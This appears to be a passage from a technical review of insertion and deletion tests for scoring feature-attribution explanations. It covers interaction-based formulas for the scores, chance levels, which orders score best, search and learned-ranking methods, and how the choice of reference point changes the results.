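The interactions depend on which point is the anchor, but the score does not. In the worked example, going from x′ back to x changes the separate effects of features 1, 2 and 3 to −1.5, −0.5 and −1, while the interaction between features 1 and 2 is still −1.5.

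### From interactions to the area

Let last(u) be the position in the insertion order of the last member of u to change, with last(∅) = 0. After k switches, the output contains $\Delta_u$ only if all members of u are among the first k features, which means that last(u) is at most k. So $\Delta_u$ is present at points last(u), last(u) + 1, and so on up to n. That is n − last(u) + 1 points, and adding up the outputs gives

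$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{u}\bigl(n-\text{last}(u)+1\bigr)\Delta_u .$$

This is the main theorem of Hama and colleagues. They credit Mase and colleagues with the key step, that an interaction is absent until all its members have changed.

The output at x is $\Delta_\varnothing$ and the output at x′ is the sum of all the $\Delta_u$. The AUL therefore counts $\Delta_\varnothing$ n + 1 times and everything else (n + 1)/2 times. Subtracting it gives

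$$\text{ABC}=\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\Bigl(\frac{n+1}{2}-\text{last}(u)\Bigr)\Delta_u .$$

For deletion, let first(u) be the position of the earliest member of u, still counting in insertion order. The deletion test runs backwards, so this member is the last of the set to change, at step n + 1 − first(u). The interaction is then present at first(u) points, and

$$\text{ABC}'=\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\Bigl(\frac{n+1}{2}-\text{first}(u)\Bigr)\Delta_u .$$

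In the worked example, the separate effects contribute 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 2 to both scores. The last member of the interaction between features 1 and 2 is in position 2, where the insertion weight is zero, so the interaction adds nothing to the ABC, which stays at 2. Its first member is in position 1, where the weight is 1, so the interaction lowers the ABC′ to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Subtracting the two formulas shows what separates insertion from deletion:

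$$\text{ABC}-\text{ABC}'=\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\bigl(\text{first}(u)-\text{last}(u)\bigr)\Delta_u .$$

For a single feature, first and last are the same position, so the two scores can differ only if the model has interactions between these two points. Equal scores don't prove that it has none, because interactions can cancel.

The formula shows what makes a ranking score well, but it is impractical for computing the score, since 38 features have about 275 billion subsets.

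### Which orders the score favours

The weight (n + 1)/2 − last(u) is largest when a set is complete early. An insertion order scores well if it puts large positive effects first and large negative effects last, and if it completes positive interactions early and negative ones late. Placing one member late is enough to delay a negative interaction, because the interaction doesn't affect the curve until every member has changed. A lower curve is better in the deletion test, so the roles of positive and negative are reversed.

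| Part of the output | Insertion order | Deletion order |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect of one feature | switch it early | switch it late |
| Negative effect of one feature | switch it late | switch it early |
| Positive interaction | switch every member early | hold back at least one member |
| Negative interaction | hold back at least one member | switch every member early |

These aims can conflict. In the worked example, feature 2 has a larger effect than feature 3, which is a reason to switch it earlier, but switching it after feature 1 also triggers their negative interaction. Moving feature 2 from second place to last lowers the ABC by 1 through the separate effects and raises it by 1.5 through the interaction. The ABC therefore rises from 2 to 2.5, even though the Shapley value ranks feature 2 above feature 3.

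Many papers treat a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This works when the separate effects are positive, as they are here, but it can fail when features lower the output. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, the two changes are redundant, since either one alone takes the output from 1 to 0. But their interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, because the output after both changes is 0, while adding the two separate effects of −1 to the starting output of 1 would give −1.

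*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) finds a more general problem, proving that no single number can capture unique contributions, redundancy and synergy together. It considers a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If all three inputs go from 0 to 1, each input's separate effect is 1, each pair has an interaction of −2, and the interaction of all three is +4. These signs would usually be read as redundancy within each pair and synergy among all three.

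The ABC formula needs only the size and sign of each interaction, so it avoids this problem of interpretation. For this model, every order gives the curve 0, 1, 0, 1, and both scores are zero because the large interactions cancel.

Interactions among many features can also shift the score whatever the ranking. A set u cannot be complete before position |u|, so its insertion weight is negative in every order if |u| > (n + 1)/2. Suppose a model approves a loan only if three conditions are met, and x meets none of them while x′ meets all three. Now compare it with a model that requires any one of the conditions. The conditions are interchangeable in both cases, so no ranking of them is better than another. The first model's curve is 0, 0, 0, 1 in every order, which gives an ABC of −1 and an ABC′ of +1. The second model's curve is 0, 1, 1, 1, which gives an ABC of +1 and an ABC′ of −1.

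### What a random order scores

The loan examples show that an uninformative ranking does not always score zero. To find the average score of a random order, we need the average position of the last member of each set.

Suppose that u has k members and that all orders are equally likely. The members divide the other n − k features into k + 1 groups: those before the first member, those between one member and the next, and those after the last. By symmetry, each group has the same average size, (n − k)/(k + 1). The last member's average position is n minus the average number of features after it:

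$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(\text{last}(u)\bigr)=n-\frac{n-k}{k+1}=\frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}.$$

Hama and colleagues reach the same result by counting combinations. Substituting it into the formula for the ABC gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ABC})=\frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\frac{1-|u|}{|u|+1}\,\Delta_u .$$

The fraction is zero for single features, so a random order scores zero on average in an additive model. It is −1/3 for pairs, −1/2 for sets of three, and closer to −1 for larger sets. Positive interactions therefore lower the average insertion score, and negative ones raise it.

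On average, the first member of a set is as far from the start of the order as the last member is from the end, so the average positions of the two add up to n + 1. This makes the average deletion score exactly the negative of the average insertion score:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ABC}')=-\mathbb{E}(\text{ABC}),\qquad \mathbb{E}(\text{ABC}+\text{ABC}')=0 .$$

The symmetry between an order and its reverse already implies that the sum averages to zero. The formulas also show that the cancellation happens separately for each interaction, so it doesn't depend on positive and negative interactions balancing out.

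The worked example is small enough to check by hand. Its only interaction is −1.5, between two features, so the average ABC should be 2 × (−1/3) × (−1.5) = 1. These are the scores of all six orders:

| Insertion order | ABC | ABC′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
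| 3, 2, 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Mean | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Five of the six orders have a positive insertion score, and five have a negative deletion score. An ABC of 0.5 is positive but below the average for a random order. The Shapley order, 1, 2, 3, scores 1 above the random average on insertion and 1.5 above it on deletion, even though its deletion score is the lower of the two.

The chance level also depends on the scale of the output. Hama and colleagues point out that logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but has interactions of every order once the output is a probability. Suppose x has log-odds of 0 and switching either of two features adds 2. On the log-odds scale, the curve is 0, 2, 4, a straight line, so the ABC is zero. As probabilities, the outputs are about 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the ABC is 0.14. Both orders get this score because the features have identical effects.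 The positive score comes entirely from the nonlinear conversion of log-odds to probabilities.

### Measuring the chance level

Zero is thus the chance level for the sum of the two scores, but not for either score alone. An insertion or deletion score reported separately therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random orders on the same pairs of points. Sarpong and Commey include this comparison in their description of the tests, where a faithful attribution should make the output move quickly relative to a random order.

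The chance level is the same for every method tested on the same pairs, so subtracting it doesn't change which method scores best. The chance level matters for claiming that a method is better than guessing, or for comparing an insertion score with a deletion score. Even for the sum, where the average is known, random orders show how much scores vary by luck. In the worked example, the sum ranges from −2.5 to 2.5.

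Calculating the chance level exactly requires the outputs at all 2ⁿ hybrid points, so in practice testers estimate it by shuffling the features. A single shuffle gives a poor estimate. In the worked example, the ABC of a random order has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the chance level.

Running each shuffle backwards as well makes the estimate more precise. In an additive model, the scores of an order and its reverse cancel exactly, so averaging the two removes the variation due to separate effects and leaves only what interactions contribute. In the worked example, the average of an order and its reverse has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.71 for the average of two independent shuffles. The extra curve also provides the deletion score for the same shuffle, so a tester who wants both scores has to run it anyway.

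*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) masked image pixels at random and found that the class score fell quickly at first, even compared with masking guided by an explanation. The paper attributes part of the drop to isolated masked pixels, which make the picture unlike anything in the training data. If the random curve stays below the straight line for most of its length, random orders have a positive average deletion score and a negative average insertion score. A positive ABC′ on a photograph would then be weak evidence for an attribution unless it exceeded the random score.

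## Which order scores best, and methods that search for it

A random order gives the chance level of the score, and the best possible order gives its maximum. In an additive model, sorting the features by their separate effects achieves this maximum. When features interact, a natural alternative is to sort them by Shapley value, which divides each interaction among the features involved. Hama and colleagues show that this order is best for a class of models that includes logistic regression, but not in general.

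### Where the Shapley order falls short

In the worked example, the Shapley order 1, 2, 3 has an ABC of 2, while the order 1, 3, 2 has an ABC of 2.5. Feature 2's Shapley value of 1.25 is partly based on orders in which it changes before feature 1. Both orders change feature 1 first, so feature 2 adds only 0.5, less than the 1 that feature 3 adds.

Swapping two adjacent features in an order changes only one point on the curve. If the features in S have already changed and i and j come next, putting i first gives the higher ABC exactly when v(S ∪ {i}) is greater than v(S ∪ {j}). Here the output is 14 with feature 3 second and 13.5 with feature 2 second.

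The size of the overlap determines whether the Shapley order fails. If the interaction is d instead of −1.5, the order 1, 2, 3 scores 2 for any d, and the order 1, 3, 2 scores 1 − d, which is higher once d is below −1. But feature 2's Shapley value is 2 + d/2, which stays above feature 3's value of 1 until d falls below −2. Between −1 and −2, the Shapley order is therefore still 1, 2, 3, which scores less than 1, 3, 2. Between −2 and −4, the Shapley order is 1, 3, 2 and is the best again. Below −4, feature 1's Shapley value of 3 + d/2 falls below 1, and the Shapley order becomes 3, 1, 2, which scores 2 less than 1, 3, 2.

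### Increasing functions of additive models

Logistic regression has interactions of every order on the probability scale, yet the Shapley order is still the best. This follows from the model's form, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is additive and g is increasing. In logistic regression, h is the log-odds and g converts it to a probability. Switching feature j changes h by $d_j$.

Suppose i and j are adjacent in the order and $d_i$ is larger than $d_j$. Whichever features have already been switched, switching i next gives a higher h, and therefore a higher output, than switching j next. So if j comes first, swapping the two raises the ABC. As in an additive model, repeated swaps end with the features sorted by decreasing effect, which here is $d_j$. For the same reason, the reverse order keeps the deletion curve as low as possible, so one ranking maximises both scores.

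The Shapley values put the features in this order too. Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula for two features i and j gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr).$$

Every weight is positive. If $d_i$ is larger than $d_j$, every difference in the sum is also positive, so $i$ has a larger Shapley value than $j$.

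Integrated gradients also finds the best order in logistic regression, where h is linear and g is differentiable. The derivative with respect to each feature is its coefficient times the slope of g, so

$$A_j=d_j\int_0^1 g'\bigl(h(x+t(x'-x))\bigr)\,dt .$$

The integral is the same positive number for every feature, so sorting by $A_j$ is the same as sorting by $d_j$.

This argument needs h to be linear, not just additive. Suppose that, along the straight path from x to x′, feature 1 adds 1 to h during the first half and feature 2 adds 1.1 during the second half. Let h and g(h) both start at 0, with g rising by 10 per unit of h until h reaches 1 and by 1 per unit after that. Integrated gradients gives feature 1 an attribution of 10 and feature 2 only 1.1, because feature 2 changes after g's slope has dropped to 1. But switching feature 2 first gives an output of 10.1, compared with 10 for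 switching feature 1 first. The Shapley values also rank feature 2 first, with 5.6 against 5.5 for feature 1. Rounding off the corners slightly to make the functions differentiable would not change either ranking.

### Pairs of features and the summed score

The Shapley order does better when the two scores are added together. This follows from the formulas for ABC and ABC′ in terms of interactions, which add up to

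$$\text{ABC}+\text{ABC}'=\sum_{u\ne\varnothing}\bigl(n+1-\text{first}(u)-\text{last}(u)\bigr)\Delta_u .$$

Let $p_j$ be the position of feature j in the insertion order. For a single feature, the first and last positions are both $p_j$, so the weight is $n+1-2p_j$. For a pair, the first and last positions add up to $p_i+p_j$, whichever of the two comes first. The pair's weight is therefore the average of its members' weights, which has the same effect as giving half of the interaction to each feature. The Shapley value divides a pair's interaction in the same way. If the model has no interactions of more than two features, then

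$$\text{ABC}+\text{ABC}'=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(n+1-2p_j)\,\phi_j .$$

The weights fall by 2 with each place in the order, so sorting by decreasing Shapley value maximises the sum. In the worked example, the weights are 2, 0 and −2, and the Shapley order scores 2 × 2.25 − 2 × 1 = 2.5. Switching to the order 1, 3, 2 gains 0.5 on insertion but loses 1 on deletion, so the sum falls to 2.

If a model has only pairwise interactions, its Shapley values are also easy to compute. Each one is the average of the feature's effect when it changes first and its effect when it changes last, so computing them all for n features takes 2n + 2 runs of the model, or 78 for the Bangalore data. A tester usually won't know whether a model meets this condition, but if any ranking beats the exact Shapley order on the summed score, the model must have an interaction of at least three features between the two points.

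The following example has one. It has four features and an output of 0 at the target. The features' separate effects are 2, 1, 0 and 1.1, and features 1, 2 and 3 together have an interaction of 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally among those three features, so the values are 3, 2, 1 and 1.1.

| Insertion order | Insertion curve | Deletion curve | ABC + ABC′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 (Shapley) | 0, 2, 3, 4.1, 7.1 | 0, 0, 1.1, 2.1, 7.1 | 5.9 |
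| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 2, 3, 6, 7.1 | 0, 1.1, 1.1, 2.1, 7.1 | 6.7 |

The Shapley order puts feature 4 third because 1.1 is slightly more than 1, which delays the interaction by a step. Moving feature 3 ahead of feature 4 lowers the sum by 2.2 through the separate effects but raises it by 3 through the interaction. The resulting sum of 6.7 is the highest of all 24 orders. This failure requires at least four features. With only three, an interaction of all three starts at position 1 and ends at position 3 in every order, so it affects every order's sum equally.

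### Searching one step at a time

A different approach is to search for the best order directly. The simplest method is a greedy search, which tries every remaining feature at each step and keeps the one that gives the highest output. For n features, this takes n(n + 1)/2 runs of the model, which is 1,225 for an image divided into 49 patches and more than a billion for one treated as 50,176 separate pixels.

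On the three-feature example, greedy search finds the order 1, 3, 2, which has the best insertion score. On the four-feature example, it chooses feature 4 at the second step because that raises the output to 3.1, while feature 2 would raise it only to 3. The curve becomes 0, 2, 3.1, 4.1, 7.1, with an AUC of 16.3, compared with 18.1 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The greedy choice does not account for the later benefit of feature 3, which adds nothing until features 1 and 2 have both changed.

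Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, address this weakness for images divided into 64 regions. One of their methods merges regions into larger groups and tests pairs of groups before the greedy search begins. The other draws random sets of k regions, keeps the sets that score highest, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw. In one example, starting the greedy search from a set found this way raised the insertion AUC from 0.772 to 0.889.

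Beam search changes greedy search less drastically, by keeping several partial orders at each step instead of one. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, kept 100 partial orders to explain a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their score is the area between the two curves divided by n + 1, the same as SRG. Beam search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.578 for SHAP. Random orders averaged 0.006, close to the zero that the theory predicts for the summed score.

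### TRACE: searching over whole orders

Wang and Wang's method, TRACE (short for trajectory importance), searches over complete orders. It is unrelated to Gu and colleagues' random-set method of the same name. TRACE relies on the fact that the score depends only on the order of the attributions, not their sizes. The best explanation under the score is therefore the best of n! orders, or about 6 × 10⁶² for 49 patches.

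They use simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck:

1. Start from a random order of the patches.
2. Swap two patches chosen at random and recompute the score.
3. Keep the swap if the score rises. If it falls by an amount δ, keep the swap with probability exp(−δ/T).
4. Multiply the temperature T by 0.999, which makes bad swaps less likely to survive, and go back to step 2.

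They allow swaps between any two patches, not only neighbours. Any order of 49 patches is then at most 48 swaps from any other, compared with up to 1,176 if only neighbours can be swapped. In a comparison that gave every algorithm 200 seconds, annealing did best. Hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, came second, and Wang and Wang suggest that the problem may have few local optima.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, with deleted patches set to zero. The score is the sum of the gaps between the LeRF and MoRF curves. Grad-CAM, the strongest existing method on this model, builds a coarse heat map from the activations of a late layer, weighted by their gradients.

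| Method | LeRF − MoRF | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10.28 | 0.12 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| Greedy search, LeRF only | 27.09 | 0.66 |
| Annealing, 100 swaps | 28.42 | 4.1 |
| Annealing, 5,000 swaps | 31.69 | 201 |

Dividing each score by 49 gives an average gap in class probability of 0.65 for the longest search and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Random orders average zero, so Grad-CAM's score is about halfway between chance and the best order found. TRACE also scored highest on the other five networks Wang and Wang tested, and when patches were set to the mean colour or blurred.

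A bound called complete search helps check how close annealing comes to the optimum. For each number of patches k, it finds the best set of size k without requiring that set to contain the previous one. No order can beat the total score of these sets. In the four-feature example, the best insertion sets of sizes 1, 2 and 3 are {1}, {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, which give a total of 18.2. The best order reaches only 18.1, because no order can produce both {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. On images divided into 16 patches, the annealing curve and the bound were almost indistinguishable, so annealing is close to optimal at that size. There is no such check for the 49 patches used in the table.

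With so few patches, it is possible to find the exact optimum. Let B(S) be the largest sum of outputs along any path that switches exactly the features in S. The last feature to change must be one of them, so

$$B(S)=v(S)+\max_{i\in S}B(S\setminus\{i\}),\qquad B(\varnothing)=v(\varnothing),$$

and B(N) is the highest possible AUC. Replacing v(S) with v(S) − v(N∖S) gives the highest possible ABC + ABC′. The calculation needs the outputs at all 2ⁿ hybrid points, which is 65,536 for 16 features and about a million for 20. Complete search needs the same outputs, so a tester who can afford the bound can have the optimum itself.

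Wang and Wang state that finding the best MoRF order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in n. Their printed proof has a gap. It turns the outputs along the curve into the costs of a travelling salesman's trips between cities. This requires each output to depend on the order in which features changed, but a model's output depends only on which features have changed.

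The conclusion is still correct, and can be proved by reduction from a different problem. Suppose links join some pairs of features, and the model's output is the number of links with exactly one end switched. Each link counts towards the output from when its first end changes until its second does. The AUC is therefore the total length of the links when the features are placed in a row in the order they change. Finding the row with the shortest total length is the minimum linear arrangement problem, which is NP-hard. Since this model has no interactions beyond pairs, the Shapley order maximises its summed score, which is zero for every order. So optimising one curve can be far harder than optimising the sum of the two scores.

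### Training a network to produce the ranking

Searching separately for every image is slow. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network to predict a good ranking, a method they call Ra-NEM. They present it as the first to optimise the curves directly, but Zhou and Shah had already done so with beam search, and Wang and Wang had used annealing.

The area under an insertion curve is the average output over all numbers k of retained pixels, so Ra-NEM trains on six sampled values of k for each image. For each k, it keeps the top k pixels of the current ranking, replaces the rest, and adjusts the second network to raise the class probability, leaving the model being explained unchanged. Sorting has no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the attributions before sorting and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off at k to compute gradients.

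Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. Their score is the insertion AUC with blurred replacements minus the deletion AUC with zeros. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, and the next method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), averaged 0.455. IBA's average excludes one classifier, the vision transformer. Ra-NEM still leads on the other three, with an average of 0.490.

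Despite its average score, Ra-NEM did poorly on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it came fifth with 0.395. RISE came first with 0.532. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in one pass, whereas most of its competitors use the model's output for the particular image and can correct their errors. The single pass makes Ra-NEM much faster, at 0.004 seconds per image compared with about 13 for RISE.

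They also scored three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with three ways of replacing the removed pixels:

| Removed pixels replaced by | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred image | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three replacements, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained on all three, so the table does not show how well its rankings work with a replacement not used in training.

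In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a ranking network in a similar way but make the sorting smooth. Their method, AHA, compares each region's attribution with a list of evenly spaced target ranks and produces a table that can split a region between ranks, such as 80% first place and 20% second. Each row and column adds up to 1. Adding up the first k rows gives a soft mask of the top k regions, and gradients can pass through it.

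Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would let the network exploit fine patterns that happen to disrupt the classifier. They therefore rank grid squares, vary the grid's size and position during training, and penalise isolated peaks in the heat map.

On a vision transformer, AHA scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion in a single pass, below the 0.496 of TIS, an existing method that removes subsets of image patches and records the effect. AHA's score rose to 0.527 after three extra training steps on each test image, with smooth versions of the same insertion and deletion scores as the objective. Even with these steps, AHA took about half as long as TIS.

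### Whether the best-scoring order is the explanation one wants

If the score defines how good an explanation is, the order with the highest score is the best explanation. Wang and Wang point out that every metric has such an optimum and ask whether it is "the desired explanation."

For some metrics, the best-scoring explanation is clearly not a good one. Zhou and Shah discuss a metric that checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the classifier's decision. Removing each word on its own and ranking the words by the effect is provably optimal for this metric. Yet in a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", removing any one of the adjectives may change nothing, because the other two remain. Insertion and deletion tests handle this case better because they remove words cumulatively.

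Search methods have a different weakness: they can find orders that break the image instead of removing evidence. Wang and Wang saw signs of this when they optimised the two curves separately. Orders optimised for MoRF did very badly on LeRF. Removing the patches they ranked as unimportant first made the prediction drop quickly, so those patches did matter. Wang and Wang conclude that the difference between the two curves is the safest target and MoRF alone is the riskiest, especially with small patches.

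Møller and colleagues defend optimising the curves on the grounds that researchers already accept them as a measure of whether an attribution reflects the model. They try to limit overfitting by training with three replacements and random values of k, and they check Ra-NEM on other metrics. These checks vary in how much they add:

- **Smallest deletion that changes the prediction.** On ResNet50, Ra-NEM needed to remove 16.8% of the image, compared with 24.2% for RISE. But this number comes from removing pixels in ranked order and setting them to zero, so it is close to the deletion test itself.
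- **Stability under small changes to the image.** Ra-NEM had the best average score, 0.152, with IBA next at 0.189. This is a separate property, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.
- **Randomising the model's weights.** Ra-NEM's rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.051. Møller and colleagues take this as evidence that the method has not merely learned to outline objects. However, Ra-NEM reads the model's internal activations, so scrambling the weights would also disrupt a network that had learned to outline objects.

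Metrics that use the sizes of the attributions give a more independent check. Schinagl and colleagues fade out the parts of the image that a heat map marks as unimportant and measure how far the class score falls, with a smaller fall being better. On the transformer described above, the score fell by an average of 11.2% with TIS and 12.5% with AHA after its extra steps, so AHA did not keep the lead it had on insertion and deletion. AHA did better than TIS on a version of the transformer with larger patches, where the falls were 7.8% and 9.7%. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that insertion and deletion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

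Other evidence is more favourable to optimising the score. Zhou and Shah found that their beam search did well on average on several metrics it had not optimised and was competitive in tests with known answers. They found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests attributions on artificial models whose relevant pixels are known in advance. The insertion and deletion rankings of methods agreed closely with the truth on these models. Wang and Wang compared two bird classifiers, one trained on pictures where water birds almost always appeared over water. For the same test picture, TRACE highlighted the coastline for that classifier and the bird's wings for the other.

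These results support using an optimised order to find what a model relies on, at least with large patches or whole words. They don't justify ranking methods by the score when only some of them optimise it, because those methods have an advantage even over others that describe the model equally well. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, train the predictor itself so that its explanations score better. A higher score then reflects a change in the model as well as in the explanation, so it can't be compared with scores for the original model.

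An optimised order also doesn't show how much each feature contributes. TRACE and Ra-NEM can rank a house's age above its parking space, but they don't estimate how many thousands of dollars each accounts for. Shapley values and integrated gradients estimate these amounts, which add up to the difference in price. Someone who needs them may reasonably prefer a Shapley explanation even when a search finds an order with a higher score.

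## Choosing the reference point

Shapley value and integrated gradients attributions depend on the reference point as well as the target, and so does the order in which the test switches the features. The ABC formula works for any pair of points, so the tester has to choose the reference point.

### How the reference fixes the question

An attribution explains why the model gave one output and not another, and the reference determines what that other output is. The house from the first section (120 m², 30 years old, no parking space, priced at 220) gets different attributions from the same model when the reference changes:

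| Reference | Its price | Floor area | Age | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second house (90 m², 10 years, parking) | 225 | −60 | +40 | +25 |
| The same house with a parking space added | 245 | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| Every feature set to zero | 40 | −240 | +60 | 0 |
| An average house (100 m², 25 years, 0.6 parking spaces) | 205 | −40 | +10 | +15 |

All four explanations are correct. A buyer choosing between two houses needs the first row, and an owner wondering whether to build a parking space needs the second. The insertion order also changes, with age first when the reference is the second house and parking first when it is the average house. An attribution that is right for one reference can therefore score badly in a test that uses another.

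The all-zero reference gives parking no credit because the house already has a zero for parking, even though a space would add 25 to the price. Hama and colleagues cite a warning from Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee about the same problem in images, where a reference of one solid colour cannot reveal the importance of pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues also point out that zero is a bad reference for blood sugar.

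The choice of reference can determine whether a prediction seems to depend on many features or only a few. Hama and colleagues describe an image altered in a handful of pixels so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. A deletion test with the altered image as reference will show that changing a few pixels is enough to change the prediction. An insertion test that starts from a blurred copy may show that the prediction depends on many pixels. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things.

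### The main options

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the ways explanation methods remove features. Insertion and deletion tests use many of the same replacements for removed features.

| Reference | Where the values come from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Black, grey, zero or another default | Features that already have this value get no credit |
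| Average | The mean of each feature over the data | The point may be impossible, like 0.6 of a parking space |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the target | Some of the information survives |
| Noise | Random numbers | The score varies from one draw to the next |
| Inpainting | A guess based on the features that remain | The guess may restore the evidence |
| Random real observation | Another row or photograph | The two points may be far apart |
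| Nearby real observation with a very different prediction | A search through the data | The selected pairs are not typical |

*IBO* (2024) compares several of these replacements for microscope images of tissue. Blurring keeps a region similar to its surroundings but only obscures the information there. Sampling colours from the image's histogram gives a more realistic result than using a uniform mean colour, but can still introduce artefacts.

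Picard and colleagues show that inpainting, though it looks the most natural, can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it first, and the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The output barely changes, and the attribution gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image. They propose a separate reference for each model, made by adjusting an image until the activity in the network's penultimate layer is close to zero.

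The ABC formulas assume that every order starts at x and ends at the same x′. When x′ is random noise, drawing new noise at each step breaks this assumption. The insertion and deletion curves then end at different points, so no single straight line joins the ends of both. Drawing the noise once for each target avoids this problem, and repeating the whole test with several draws shows how much the score depends on which noise was drawn.

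With real observations, the tester also needs a rule for pairing targets with references, which Hama and colleagues call a policy. For the Bangalore houses, they consider only references that differ from the target in at least 12 features, which makes the attribution problem harder. They keep the 20 nearest of these to reduce the risk of unrealistic hybrids. From those 20, they choose the house whose predicted price is furthest from the target's, because two similar houses with very different prices are the pair most in need of an explanation. The drawback is that the average score describes pairs chosen for their large differences rather than typical pairs.

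A tester can also run the test against many real references and average the scores, which differs from running it once against the average point. In the house model, the average attributions are the same either way because the model is linear, but the model has to price a house with 0.6 of a parking space only in the single test.

### One photograph, four references

Hama and colleagues used four reference images to score a heat map for their albatross photograph. They made the heat map by averaging integrated gradients over 300 random-noise references. The classifier was EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet. As usual for images, a lower deletion AUC and a higher insertion AUC are better.

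| Reference image | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| Blurred | 0.981 | 0.740 |

The deletion AUC can be read as the share of pixels that must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. That share is 27% with a black reference and 98% with a blurred one. Blur gives the worst deletion score and the best insertion score because the blurred picture still contains enough of the bird to keep the probability high on both curves. Sarpong and Commey advise against a zero reference for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. Following that advice on this photograph would mean using a reference that removes much less of the evidence.

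Subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC cancels whatever raises both curves equally. The difference is negative for all four references, from −0.069 with black to −0.476 with the mean. Random orders average zero, so the heat map did worse than an average random order in every case. A single photograph is weak evidence against integrated gradients, but it shows that a deletion AUC of 0.27 can look good even when the heat map does worse than an average random order on the combined score.

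### Three policies on electron collisions

The second experiment by Hama and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of policies in regression. It uses data from the particle physics laboratory CERN, where each record describes a collision that produced two electrons (or positrons, their antiparticles). A neural network predicts the pair's invariant mass, which physicists can calculate from the particles' energies and momenta. The masses range from 2 to 110 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.

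There are 16 features, eight for each particle: its energy, three components of momentum, the momentum perpendicular to the beam, two angles and the charge. Only eight of the 16 are independent, and the rest can be calculated from them. The charges should have no effect on the mass. Hama and colleagues trained the network on 79,931 collisions and tested the attributions on 2,000 others. With 16 features, they could calculate the Kernel SHAP values exactly, from all 65,536 hybrid points for each pair.

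They compared three policies:

- **Counterfactual.** The reference is a real collision that differs from the target in all 16 features, including both charges. Of the 20 nearest collisions that qualify, it is the one whose predicted mass differs most from the target's.
- **One-to-one.** Collisions are paired at random. The two members of a pair differ in 14.991 features on average, mostly because charges often match.
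- **Average.** Every target has the same reference, the average of each feature. No such collision could occur, since its particles would have charges near zero.

The table gives the mean insertion (ABC) and deletion (ABC′) scores:

| Method | Counterfactual ABC | Counterfactual ABC′ | One-to-one ABC | One-to-one ABC′ | Average ABC | Average ABC′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.535 | 16.752 | 30.392 | 11.806 | 23.518 | 7.621 |
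| Integrated gradients | 18.289 | 16.315 | 28.430 | 10.643 | 21.549 | 6.856 |
| DeepLIFT | 18.118 | 16.646 | 26.740 | 11.485 | 21.333 | 7.305 |
| LIME | 17.319 | 15.845 | 27.008 | 10.877 | 11.892 | 1.420 |
| Input times gradient | 7.620 | 7.940 | 14.677 | 1.839 | 21.610 | 5.957 |
| Plain gradient | −1.310 | 0.226 | 1.707 | −5.571 | 4.803 | −4.025 |
| Random order | −0.380 | −0.268 | 3.795 | −3.797 | 4.242 | −4.323 |

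The scores are in GeV. Hama and colleagues call one score above 150 GeV anomalous because the masses only go up to 110 GeV. That comparison makes sense for an average height above the line but not for a sum over 16 steps, so they probably divided the scores by the number of steps.

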